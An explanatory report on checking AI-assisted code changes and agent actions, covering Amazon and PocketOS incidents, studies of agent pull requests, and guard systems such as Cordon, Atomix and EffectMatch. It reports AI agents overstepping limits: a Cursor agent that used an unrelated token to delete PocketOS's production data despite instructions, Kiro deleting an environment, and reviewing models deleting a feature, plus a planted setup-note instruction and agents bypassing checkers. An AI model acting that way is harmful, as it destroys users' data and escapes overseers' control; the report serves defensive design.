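Even inside one company, people can disagree about whether AI caused an incident. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, one lasting about six hours. The Financial Times reported on a briefing note for an internal engineering meeting about the outages. The note described a run of incidents over several months and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors.

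Amazon disputed the newspaper's account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has arguably made an AI-assisted change. They differ on how large a part AI played, and outsiders can't settle that without the full incident records. Amazon has a reason to play down the role of AI coding tools because it sells them. The note was written to prepare for a meeting, so it may list causes that nobody had confirmed. If Amazon is right about the wiki, a reviewer looking for badly generated code would have found nothing, because the fault began with documentation that no longer matched the system.

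### Following a change after it merges

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took individual merged pull requests by agents and people in popular GitHub projects in 2025 and searched for later ones that fixed the same file within 30 days. Two people judged whether each match in a sample repaired the earlier change, and a language model judged the rest. One of the researchers checked 60 of the repairs the model had identified and found that 54 were correct.

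Over the same period, 3.7 percent of the agents' merged changes needed such a repair, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

This seems to contradict Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs no more often than people's. The two studies drew on the same collection of pull requests but searched for faults differently. The earlier study's method often traces a bug to the wrong commit, so the newer study's checked matches deserve somewhat more weight. But the newer study counts only repairs made quickly and in a separate pull request. When an agent's change was repaired, the same agent opened the repair 69.6 percent of the time, and developers who can have an agent make a repair in a minute may fix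 small faults that others would put off.

It is hard to tell from the study how many bugs review prevents, because difficult changes probably attract both comments and bugs. Overall, the agents' changes that later needed repair had spent slightly less time in review and received fewer comments. But among changes in the same project that touched the same number of files, a change with ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing repair, and time spent in review made no clear difference.

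The number of commits was a better warning sign. A pull request that took ten times as many commits to finish had 6.1 times the odds of needing repair.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

Companies increasingly use AI to review code as well as write it. In Faros' March data, AI agents reviewed a quarter of all pull requests, up from none in its previous dataset. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a company where automated review overtook human review, while the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled.

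They also cite two industry tests of accuracy. A system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a precision of 75 percent, meaning three quarters of its comments were correct. At Ericsson, developers judged 96 percent of 206 findings to be correct and 69 percent of those important enough to fix, or about 136 findings. These are good results, but precision doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed, so a system that made one correct comment and overlooked fifty bugs would have a precision of 100 percent.

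An AI reviewer may also find fault with correct code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 16 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other 5 runs, Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature.

The instruction to fix the code implies that something is wrong with it, so a person might also have felt obliged to change something. When the researchers gave the models the results of an external rule checker, which had found no problems, the models left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, and the checker can detect only violations of the rules it contains. But the result is a reason for caution about claims such as Faros's that an AI review produced critical findings on every one of 28 merged pull requests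 that people had approved.

Heander and colleagues' study of 465 pull requests by agents measures the cost of AI review, not its accuracy. Four reviewing agents and one repairing agent processed every pull request, using three different language models. The researchers compared the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) with the code's score on CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability from 1 to 10. They registered their plan publicly after the reviewing agents had started but before the repairing agent ran. One of the researchers, Borg, works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

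Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens for changes of the same size. That adds up to roughly 22 to 35 percent fewer tokens for a typical pull request in healthy code (score 9.7) than for a typical one in unhealthy code (score 2.8). On unhealthy code, the reviewing agents took more steps but didn't make more comments.

Technical debt may therefore make AI review more expensive, as it does human maintenance. However, the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for the size of the files the agents had to read. They think unhealthy code costs more mainly because it tends to be in long files, so a team that raises its code health score without shortening those files may save very little.

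## How can an agent's action be checked before it takes effect?

Code review covers only changes that go through a pull request. An agent with the right password can also run a command, query a live database or send a request to a cloud provider, and these usually take effect within seconds. A team can still put checks in the way. Suppose the lamp shop's owner asks an agent to delete unpaid orders more than 90 days old:

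| Step | What happens at the lamp shop |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's database account can delete rows from the orders table, but can't remove the table or touch the backups |
| Rule check | A program rejects any deletion that has no date condition |
| Dry run | The database makes the deletion, counts 212 orders and reverses it |
| Approval | Because the count is over 100, a person looks at it and at a few of the orders |
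| Execution | The system runs exactly the command that the person approved |
| Check of the result | A program confirms that 212 orders are gone and nothing else has changed |

If the agent types 9 days instead of 90, the permissions and the rule don't stop the mistake, but the dry run might reveal it by counting 3,000 orders. The policy check on a Terraform plan, described earlier, similarly combines a rule check with a dry run.

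### A token with too much access

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had its production database deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume it deleted held the production data. Its backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

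Reports differ on which credential the agent used, but the two first-hand accounts are compatible, since one describes the token's purpose and the other its permissions. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove website addresses with Railway's command-line tool. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token was account-scoped, the broadest kind.

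Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane says every token had full power. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. But Crane presumably needed to manage addresses for live services, and the token types Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a production token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

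The project's written instructions also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour may be inaccurate, but the instruction didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. Crane wrote his post before the data was restored, but he and Railway now say it has been, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

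### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Excess permissions also played a part in an Amazon incident in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the resulting outage lasted 13 hours.

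Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and denied the newspaper's report of a second one. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

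The two accounts of the cause are compatible, because a misconfigured role can allow a deletion that an agent then chooses to make. Amazon is right that the role would have been dangerous with any tool, but the tool may still have mattered, since a person with the same role might not have deleted the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which addresses the permissions whether a person or an agent uses them.

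### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Permissions and simple rules apply to one action at a time. Suppose an agent at the lamp shop may read customer records and may send email. It reads the home addresses of 400 customers to plan deliveries, then emails a summary to a supplier. Each step would be fine alone, but together they may leak personal data. Withdrawing either permission would prevent the leak, but would also stop the agent from doing much of its normal work.

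Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore propose rules that take the whole path of earlier actions into account. They write each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = probability that the next step breaks the rule

A is the agent, P is the path so far, s is the proposed step, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. An ordinary permission is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of step. The shared record matters when one agent reads the addresses and another sends the email.

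The checker can store facts about each task instead of rereading the path every time. For the lamp shop, it could record whether the agent has read personal data and whether a person has approved sending it. The rule would then reject an email to an outside address if the agent has read personal data and nobody has approved sending it.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules into one score, the probability that a step breaks at least one of them:

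score = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

With ten rules that each give a probability of 5 percent, the score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. This score is correct only if the rules are independent. If all ten react to the same customer data, the real probability could be close to 5 percent, and the checker would raise far too many alarms. Simple yes-or-no rules, which the researchers expect to be the most common, avoid this problem.

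The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, but some evidence suggests that the earlier steps contain useful information. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs. In half of them, the original mistake came within roughly the first fifth of the run. In 72 percent, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. These runs were mostly attempts to answer research questions, so the figures may not apply to agents that manage servers.

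Every action also has to go through the checker. An agent that can write and run its own programs may be able to bypass the checker by contacting a service directly, much as the agent at PocketOS sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface.

### Dry runs and trial copies

A rule that checks only the text of a command may miss what the command does. In one test of a system called Cordon, a setup note included an instruction for the agent to run a helper program that looked routine but also added a line to a file that controls remote logins. The command's name didn't indicate this change, but running the command on a copy of the files revealed it.

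A dry run's result, like a Terraform plan, can be out of date by the time the real command runs. A dry run can also have real effects. If the lamp shop's refund program contacts the payment provider during a dry run on a copied database, the customer still gets the money.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by delaying a task's effects until the whole task has been checked. The system sits between the agent and its tools. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if the changes were real, and holds emails and other outside effects in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either commits the task or aborts it.

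The condition for committing is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

In words, Cordon may commit task T only if all of the following are true:

- The task is valid under the current constraints Cₜ, which are what the user wants, what the agent is authorised to do, and the company's policy.
- The outside effects E are still waiting in the outbox.
- Cordon can still undo the local writes W and deletions D.

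### A new shipping fee

Suppose the lamp shop's carrier raises its prices, and the owner asks an agent to update the shipping fee. The agent reads the confidential contract with the carrier and sets the fee at 6 euros. It then changes a settings file, updates the fee in the live database and writes an email to the hotels that buy in bulk. In the email, the agent tells them that the carrier now charges the shop 4.20 euros per parcel.

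| Action | Before the commit | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the settings file | Cordon changes the shadow copy | W |
| Update the database on a remote server | The request waits in the outbox | E |
| Email the hotels | The message waits in the outbox | E |

There are no deletions, so D is empty. Cordon can undo the file edit, and nothing has left the outbox, so the last two conditions hold. But the record links the confidential contract to the email, and the hotels aren't authorised to see the contract. This makes the task invalid, so Cordon aborts it. The settings file and the database stay as they were, and nobody receives the email.

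The agent could remove the sentence about the carrier and try again. Applied strictly, the rule would still block the email, because the agent also derived the 6-euro fee from the contract, and a person would have to authorise sending it. A rule that follows information through summaries and calculations can block more than it should, but a filter that only searched for the contract's wording would miss a paraphrase.

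If the task is valid, Cordon copies the file to its real location and releases the two outside effects, the database change and the email. It can't guarantee that both succeed. If the database is down, the hotels may receive an email about a fee that the shop isn't charging yet. Cordon records what it sent so that someone can correct the mistake.

### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while checks that the researchers modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before the harm and detected 5 more afterwards.

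The perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers designed both the tasks and the rival defences, and the tasks covered the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. They also tested whether Cordon interfered with two sets of ordinary tasks. The success rate rose from 87.5 to 90 percent on one set and stayed at 100 percent on the other, which suggests that Cordon rarely blocks good work, at least on tasks like these.

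When every request was approved in the test, Cordon raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or by 22.7 percent. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks were 25 to 28 percent faster than with no protection. That saving probably won't carry over to normal work, because all 45 tasks were risky and Cordon could stop many of them early. The wait for approval averaged only about 12 or 13 seconds, and a real person might take much longer.

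Undoing a task's file changes took about 4 milliseconds. The work could continue correctly after all 15 rollbacks. Two common ways of restoring files with Git, a version-control tool, typically left 73 differences behind, mostly because they ignore files that Git doesn't track.

### Several agents at once

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that holds back only some actions. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone. For the new shipping fee, Atomix would update the database at once and keep the old value. If it had to abort, it would restore that value, but a customer might already have paid the new fee. It would hold back the email and tell the agent it was queued. For some actions, it relies on compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund after a charge.

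Atomix also coordinates agents that work on the same data. Suppose one agent cancels an order while another is changing its delivery address. The second agent read the order before the first cancelled it, so it is about to email the customer about a delivery that won't happen.

Atomix numbers the tasks in order. For each resource r, such as this order, it tracks how far the earlier work has progressed, a value called the frontier. Task T, whose latest recorded step has the number e(T), can commit only if:

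frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

If the cancellation is number 11 and the address change is number 12, the address change waits until the cancellation finishes. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since the second agent read it, aborts the address change and has the agent retry with the current data. Agents working on other orders don't have to wait.

Two tests compared Atomix with other methods. In the first, GPT-4.1 handled 30 retail tasks while each tool call had a 30 percent chance of going wrong. The second had 500 runs, and in each one a workflow had to be cancelled before it sent an email.

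| Method | Tasks completed cleanly, of 30 | Emails sent by mistake, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 17 | 0 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 16 | 200 |
| Undo effects afterwards | 2 | 400 |
| No protection | 0 | 500 |

Replaying from a saved state was therefore about as good at finishing tasks, but it couldn't undo a sent email. Two other methods also sent no emails by mistake, though they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix added about 7 microseconds per step, which is negligible next to the time an AI model takes to respond.

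These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 emails were sent. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid changes, and it blocked them only after the researchers added a separate check of their meaning.

The agent may also repeat its mistake after an abort. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

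### Ten real alarms in 110

Cordon can ask a person to approve a risky action. This works only if the person has time to think about each request. Suppose a check examines 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It detects 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The check raises about 110 alarms, and only 10 of them are for harmful actions. Reviewing all of them at three minutes each takes about five and a half hours. If the reviewer gets used to clicking "approve" and lets half of the harmful actions through, the system stops only five of the ten, even though the check detected nearly all of them.

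Improving detection from 99 to 100 percent would hardly change these numbers. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a company's agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that reviewers under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them. They don't measure how quickly this happens, but the volume of requests makes the concern plausible. Companies still add approvals after incidents. After outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*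 (2026). Senior engineers may spot more problems, but a company has few senior engineers to review changes.

One option is to let programs approve more of the routine work. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) proposes giving agents scripts that automatically check compliance with a company's standards, and allowing more autonomy where the scripts cover more of the task. This helps if the scripts are accurate, but scripts that often flag harmless actions recreate the problem of too many alarms.

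Another approach is to make actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. Railway's 48-hour delay makes a mistaken deletion much less serious, as long as somebody notices in time. A delay doesn't help with an email already sent or a customer record an agent has overwritten.

Teams can also make approval requests clearer and narrower. A request to "delete 3,000 orders" is easier to judge than a line of SQL. Cordon ties each approval to one action, object, destination and period of time, so an agent with permission to email the hotels can't use it to email a newspaper. But narrow approvals lead to more requests. The 45 risky tasks produced between 36 and 45 requests, depending on how they were answered in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest future work on reusing approvals within limits.

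For the most destructive actions, Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, though an agent could do that too. He also suggests a text message to the owner's phone, which would be safer as long as the agent has no access to the phone. With a text message, Crane would also have known about the deletion before it happened.

### When an approved action leaves the wrong result

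Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the request shows. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with permission to change an invoice from "pending" to "paid". When the row changes, a database trigger (a small program that runs automatically) also creates a notification. The agent made the right request and the database reported success, but nobody had approved the notification.

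In an experiment to show the limits of approval, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed descriptions of 38 actions. Each description fitted two cases, one in which the action worked as intended and one in which it had a hidden extra effect. The model approved 8 and held back 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and blocked 30 harmless actions. A better reviewer couldn't have avoided this trade-off, because the descriptions were identical in both cases.

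Their system, EffectMatch, compares results instead. Before the action, the application states exactly which lasting changes it approves, called A. EffectMatch then runs the action in a database transaction that it keeps open, and records the actual changes, E. There are three possible outcomes:

- If E is complete and equals A, the result is exact, and EffectMatch can make the changes permanent.
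- If E is complete and differs from A, the result has diverged, and EffectMatch reverses the changes.
- If EffectMatch can't tell whether it has seen every change, the result is indeterminate, and it doesn't treat the action as a success.

The invoice update would be reversed along with the notification. Just before the commit, EffectMatch also checks that the approval still applies. If the company has blocked the supplier in the meantime, the approval is no longer valid.

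EffectMatch saved all 618 correct results in a test of 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, each run three times. When the researchers left out a write, running the actions directly saved 354 incorrect results, and when they repeated a write, it saved 138. EffectMatch saved no incorrect results in either case. A simpler system that discarded the work after any error message saved 138 incorrect results in each case, and also discarded 21 correct ones.

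However, the approved outcomes in this test came from earlier runs already known to be correct. In a stricter test on 15 tasks, the researchers worked out the approved outcomes in advance from the requests and the business rules, and EffectMatch rejected all 144 incorrect results. This is better evidence that the method can work, but somebody still has to write down the right outcome. If that person misunderstands the owner's rule for free shipping, EffectMatch will accept the wrong result.

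The checks add little delay. On the business tasks, they typically added about one millisecond, although this made the very short local operations take roughly four times as long. For a PostgreSQL database, checking that every change could be observed raised the typical time from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

EffectMatch can't hold back actions on most outside services in this way. If the lamp shop's agent sends a payment to a supplier and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through. Trying again could pay the supplier twice. EffectMatch records the result as indeterminate and blocks the retry and any work that depends on the payment until someone finds out whether it went through.

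## Which faults pass every check before release?

A check tests only the conditions that somebody sets up for it, and live systems run into others. The operators of three large internet services have described in detail how a fault got past their checks and caused an outage. Nobody has attributed these outages to AI. The operators' reports on the two in 2025 describe no AI role in the changes. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked the third, in November 2026, to AI, and that Microsoft called it unrelated to AI agents. But an AI agent's changes go through the same kinds of checks, so faults in them can get through in the same ways.

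### A generated file that grew too large

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites. Its software uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. Cloudflare sends each new version to its whole network at once, because bots change their tactics quickly.

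On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some tables they could already read. This was a sensible security improvement. But the query that builds the file asked for a table's columns without saying which database the table was in, and after the change it also found the columns of an underlying copy. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file filled up with duplicates and exceeded a fixed limit of 200 features. The newest version of the traffic software crashed when it read the file. (The report doesn't fully explain the numbers. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, and doubling that gives only 120.)

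The older version of the software returned no errors but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real visitors.

The fault was harder to diagnose because Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query ran on, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack. They restored an old file at 14:30, three hours after the first errors, and all services were working again at 17:06.

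With little effort, Cloudflare could have checked each new file better before releasing it, by loading it on one test machine and keeping the previous file if the software crashed. It now plans to check its own generated files as strictly as user input. Testing the permissions change itself would have been harder, because someone would have had to know that this query depended on the old permissions. The code that builds the file hadn't changed, so nothing would have triggered a build-time check on it.

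### Valid settings and a late crash

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that directs visitors to its customers' websites. When a customer changes a setting, a part called the control plane translates it into an internal format, and servers around the world then load it. Customers expect this to take five to ten minutes.

On 29 October 2025, a series of customer changes passed through two versions of the control plane and produced settings that the servers couldn't handle. The changes were valid, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*, a customer's summary of Microsoft's review.

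Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe new settings that passed every stage of a gradual release but later led to a crash. The settings went to a few locations first and then to wider groups, and errors and delays had to stay within strict limits at each stage. They passed because the servers loaded them without trouble. The crash came when a background task later cleaned up the old settings. By then, the new settings had spread worldwide, and the system had saved them as its "last known good" copy, which automatic rollback restores.

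Recovery was slow because a crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

Here too, Microsoft could have done better beforehand. Servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, so a fault of this kind should show up within ten seconds. Microsoft has also added stages and longer waits to its rollouts, and engineers can return to any earlier saved copy of the settings. Each server was also due to get a separate process, which Microsoft calls the Food Taster, that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. Microsoft later reported that this group of repairs was complete.

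The longer waits slowed customers' changes, which took about 45 minutes to spread right after the outage. A wait also catches only the faults that appear before it ends.

A working check offers no protection if engineers bypass it. Microsoft's protection system had blocked some bad settings, but engineers bypassed it during a manual cleanup, causing an outage on 9 October that mainly affected Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends cleanups through the same stages as other changes.

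### A July fix that failed in November

No reasonable waiting period would have caught the fault behind the November 2026 Microsoft 365 outage. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect people to their email and other services. The fix ran worldwide without problems for more than three months before the servers began to lock up on 12 November. The incident lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*.

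The fix contained a fault called lock contention, in which many tasks wait for a resource that only one can use at a time. Contention gets worse on processors with more cores because more tasks compete. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had tested the fix under heavy load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three conditions triggered the fault: some servers were out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft attributes the missing servers to planned maintenance, whereas Constantin's article on the preliminary report mentions an unrelated problem from the day before. Either way, nearly 14 percent of capacity was missing.

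Automatic safeguards then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the healthy ones. Suppose 100 servers share the work equally:

| Servers still working | Load on each, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 times |
| 86 | 1.2 times |
| 50 | 2.0 times |
| 20 | 5.0 times |

In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the real servers had stopped responding. Waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it restarted.

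The usual ways of undoing a change didn't help either, because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 7:20 UTC the next morning, about 15 hours after the outage began, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

A load test on the newest machines might well have revealed the fault in July. Microsoft could also have tested a few live servers by sending them extra traffic. Either test could still have missed the fault, because the laboratory's traffic also differed from real traffic.

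### Faults that need several causes

Microsoft says that its gateways could normally have handled all three conditions together, so the conditions would not have caused an outage without the fault. The fault had done no harm from July until those conditions arose.

Testing every combination of conditions is impossible for a large system. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. A team can cover every pair with far fewer tests, but those tests might miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. Random testing is a practical compromise. Microsoft planned to use it on Front Door to generate combinations of settings its engineers wouldn't think of.

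Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes another combined failure, on 30 September 2026. A temporary pause on updates expired, so many network gateways updated and restarted within a short time, and all requested their settings. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, and the combination of slower processing and many requests overwhelmed the service that supplies the settings.

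Microsoft could have prevented part of this with a better check. Its system marked some restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings, then updated their backups. Some customers lost their connection because neither the gateway nor its backup was ready. After about 30 minutes, the affected gateways automatically loaded a locally stored copy of their last good settings and reconnected.

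### How many requests does it take to notice a fault?

Staged rollout can limit the damage from faults that earlier checks miss. If errors or delays rise in the first small group to receive a change, a program can automatically restore the previous version. Configuration changes need this protection too. In *Advancing safe deployment practices*, Microsoft warns that "no configuration change is free of risk for activating a latent code defect".

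The first stage has to be large enough to show a problem. Suppose one request in 1,000 at the lamp shop normally fails, and a new release doubles that rate. Chance alone makes the number of errors vary, so the shop needs an alarm level that a healthy release rarely reaches. A common rule is the expected number of errors plus three times its square root:

| Requests to the new release | Expected errors if healthy | Expected errors if doubled | Alarm level | Chance of noticing the doubling |
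|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 53% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 80 | 59 | 99% |

If the shop gets 100,000 requests a day and sends 5 percent of them to the new release, it needs eight days to collect 40,000. A service that gets a million requests a second and sends only 1 percent would need four seconds. Staged rollout therefore works much better for large companies than for small ones. A small team can start with a bigger share, but then a bad release reaches more customers.

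Averages can also hide a fault. If refunds make up 1 percent of requests and their error rate doubles, the overall rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.101 percent. The shop could count refund errors separately, but collecting 40,000 refunds would take 40 days even if the new release handled all the traffic. Testing a few refunds directly is faster.

A large fault is much easier to notice. If every request failed, as few as five requests would set off the alarm, so staged rollout is very good at catching a release that doesn't work at all.

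The rollout system can itself have faults. In an older Microsoft outage covered by Tech Monitor, a change was supposed to pass through five groups of machines over several days, but a hidden fault sent it to all five at once. The same fault had corrupted the records that automatic rollback relied on, so engineers had to reverse the change by hand.

Automatic responses can also make an outage worse. On 29 September 2026, an automatic check in Azure's AI services in Sweden restarted any copy of a program that couldn't reach its database. The database was working, but heavy traffic had used up the available connections. Each restart left fewer copies to handle the work, so more of them failed the check. Service began to recover when engineers stopped the check from depending on the database.

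### Why slow drift gets through

A staged rollout usually compares a new release with the one before it. Suppose each release at the lamp shop raises the error rate by 2 percent of its current value, from 0.1 to 0.102 percent the first time. Under the same alarm rule, the shop would need about 70 million requests to detect the increase reliably. It would never wait that long, so every release would pass, and after 35 releases the error rate would have doubled.

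As with duplicated code, the remedy is to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release. The shop would then notice the doubling, although it would have no single release to roll back.

Most hidden drift doesn't affect the error rate. A copied price calculation, an outdated instruction file or a server missing from the Terraform files causes no errors during the rollout. By the time one of them does damage, the original change may be months old, as Microsoft's July fix was, and other work may depend on it.

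### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores a program or its settings, but it doesn't undo what the program did in the meantime. Suppose a faulty release at the lamp shop charges some customers twice. The shop notices after an hour and rolls back, which prevents further double charges. The 12 customers already charged twice still need refunds, and one of them may owe the bank an overdraft fee. Refunds reduce the harm but don't erase it. An email with the wrong price is harder to undo, because the recipients have already seen it.

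Staged rollout doesn't limit the damage from dropped data. The shop can send 5 percent of its customers to a new program, but all customers share one database, so a dropped column disappears for everyone at once. A backup from 3 a.m. would bring the column back, but restoring the whole database from it would also erase the orders that arrived since. This is the reason to drop a column only as the last step of an expand-then-contract migration.

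The team can send messages and payments in stages. It could email the new shipping fee to five hotels and wait a day before emailing the other two hundred, or pay one supplier and confirm the amount before paying the rest.

Restoring a service doesn't undo the effects of an outage either. During the Microsoft 365 outage, some emails to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received delivery failure notices, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Microsoft found no permanently lost business emails. The outage also blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured, according to Okunytė's *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (2026).

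### Prompts and settings that passed the tests

A company that sells an AI agent also ships configuration, including the instructions the model receives and settings for how long it should reason. A bad change to this configuration may make the agent's answers worse without causing a crash or error message.

Anthropic described such a case in April 2026, after weeks of complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. It traced them to three separate changes:

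| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | Weaker answers on hard tasks |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Lower coding quality |

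The lower reasoning effort was a misjudged trade-off more than a hidden fault. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results with much shorter waits, but users preferred the better answers. The bug in the second change passed code review and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that someone had left and resumed. A test that resumed an old session and continued for several turns could have exposed it.

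The instruction to write less came closest to passing every check. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3 percent. Anthropic could therefore have checked the change better before release, but a drop that small is easy to miss or dismiss as chance. If an agent normally solves 80 of 100 test tasks and a prompt change lowers that to 77, the drop could be smaller than the difference between two runs with the same prompt.

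The three changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the agent's performance. A prompt is easy to roll back once someone has identified it as the cause, but the code Claude Code wrote in the meantime stayed in users' repositories.
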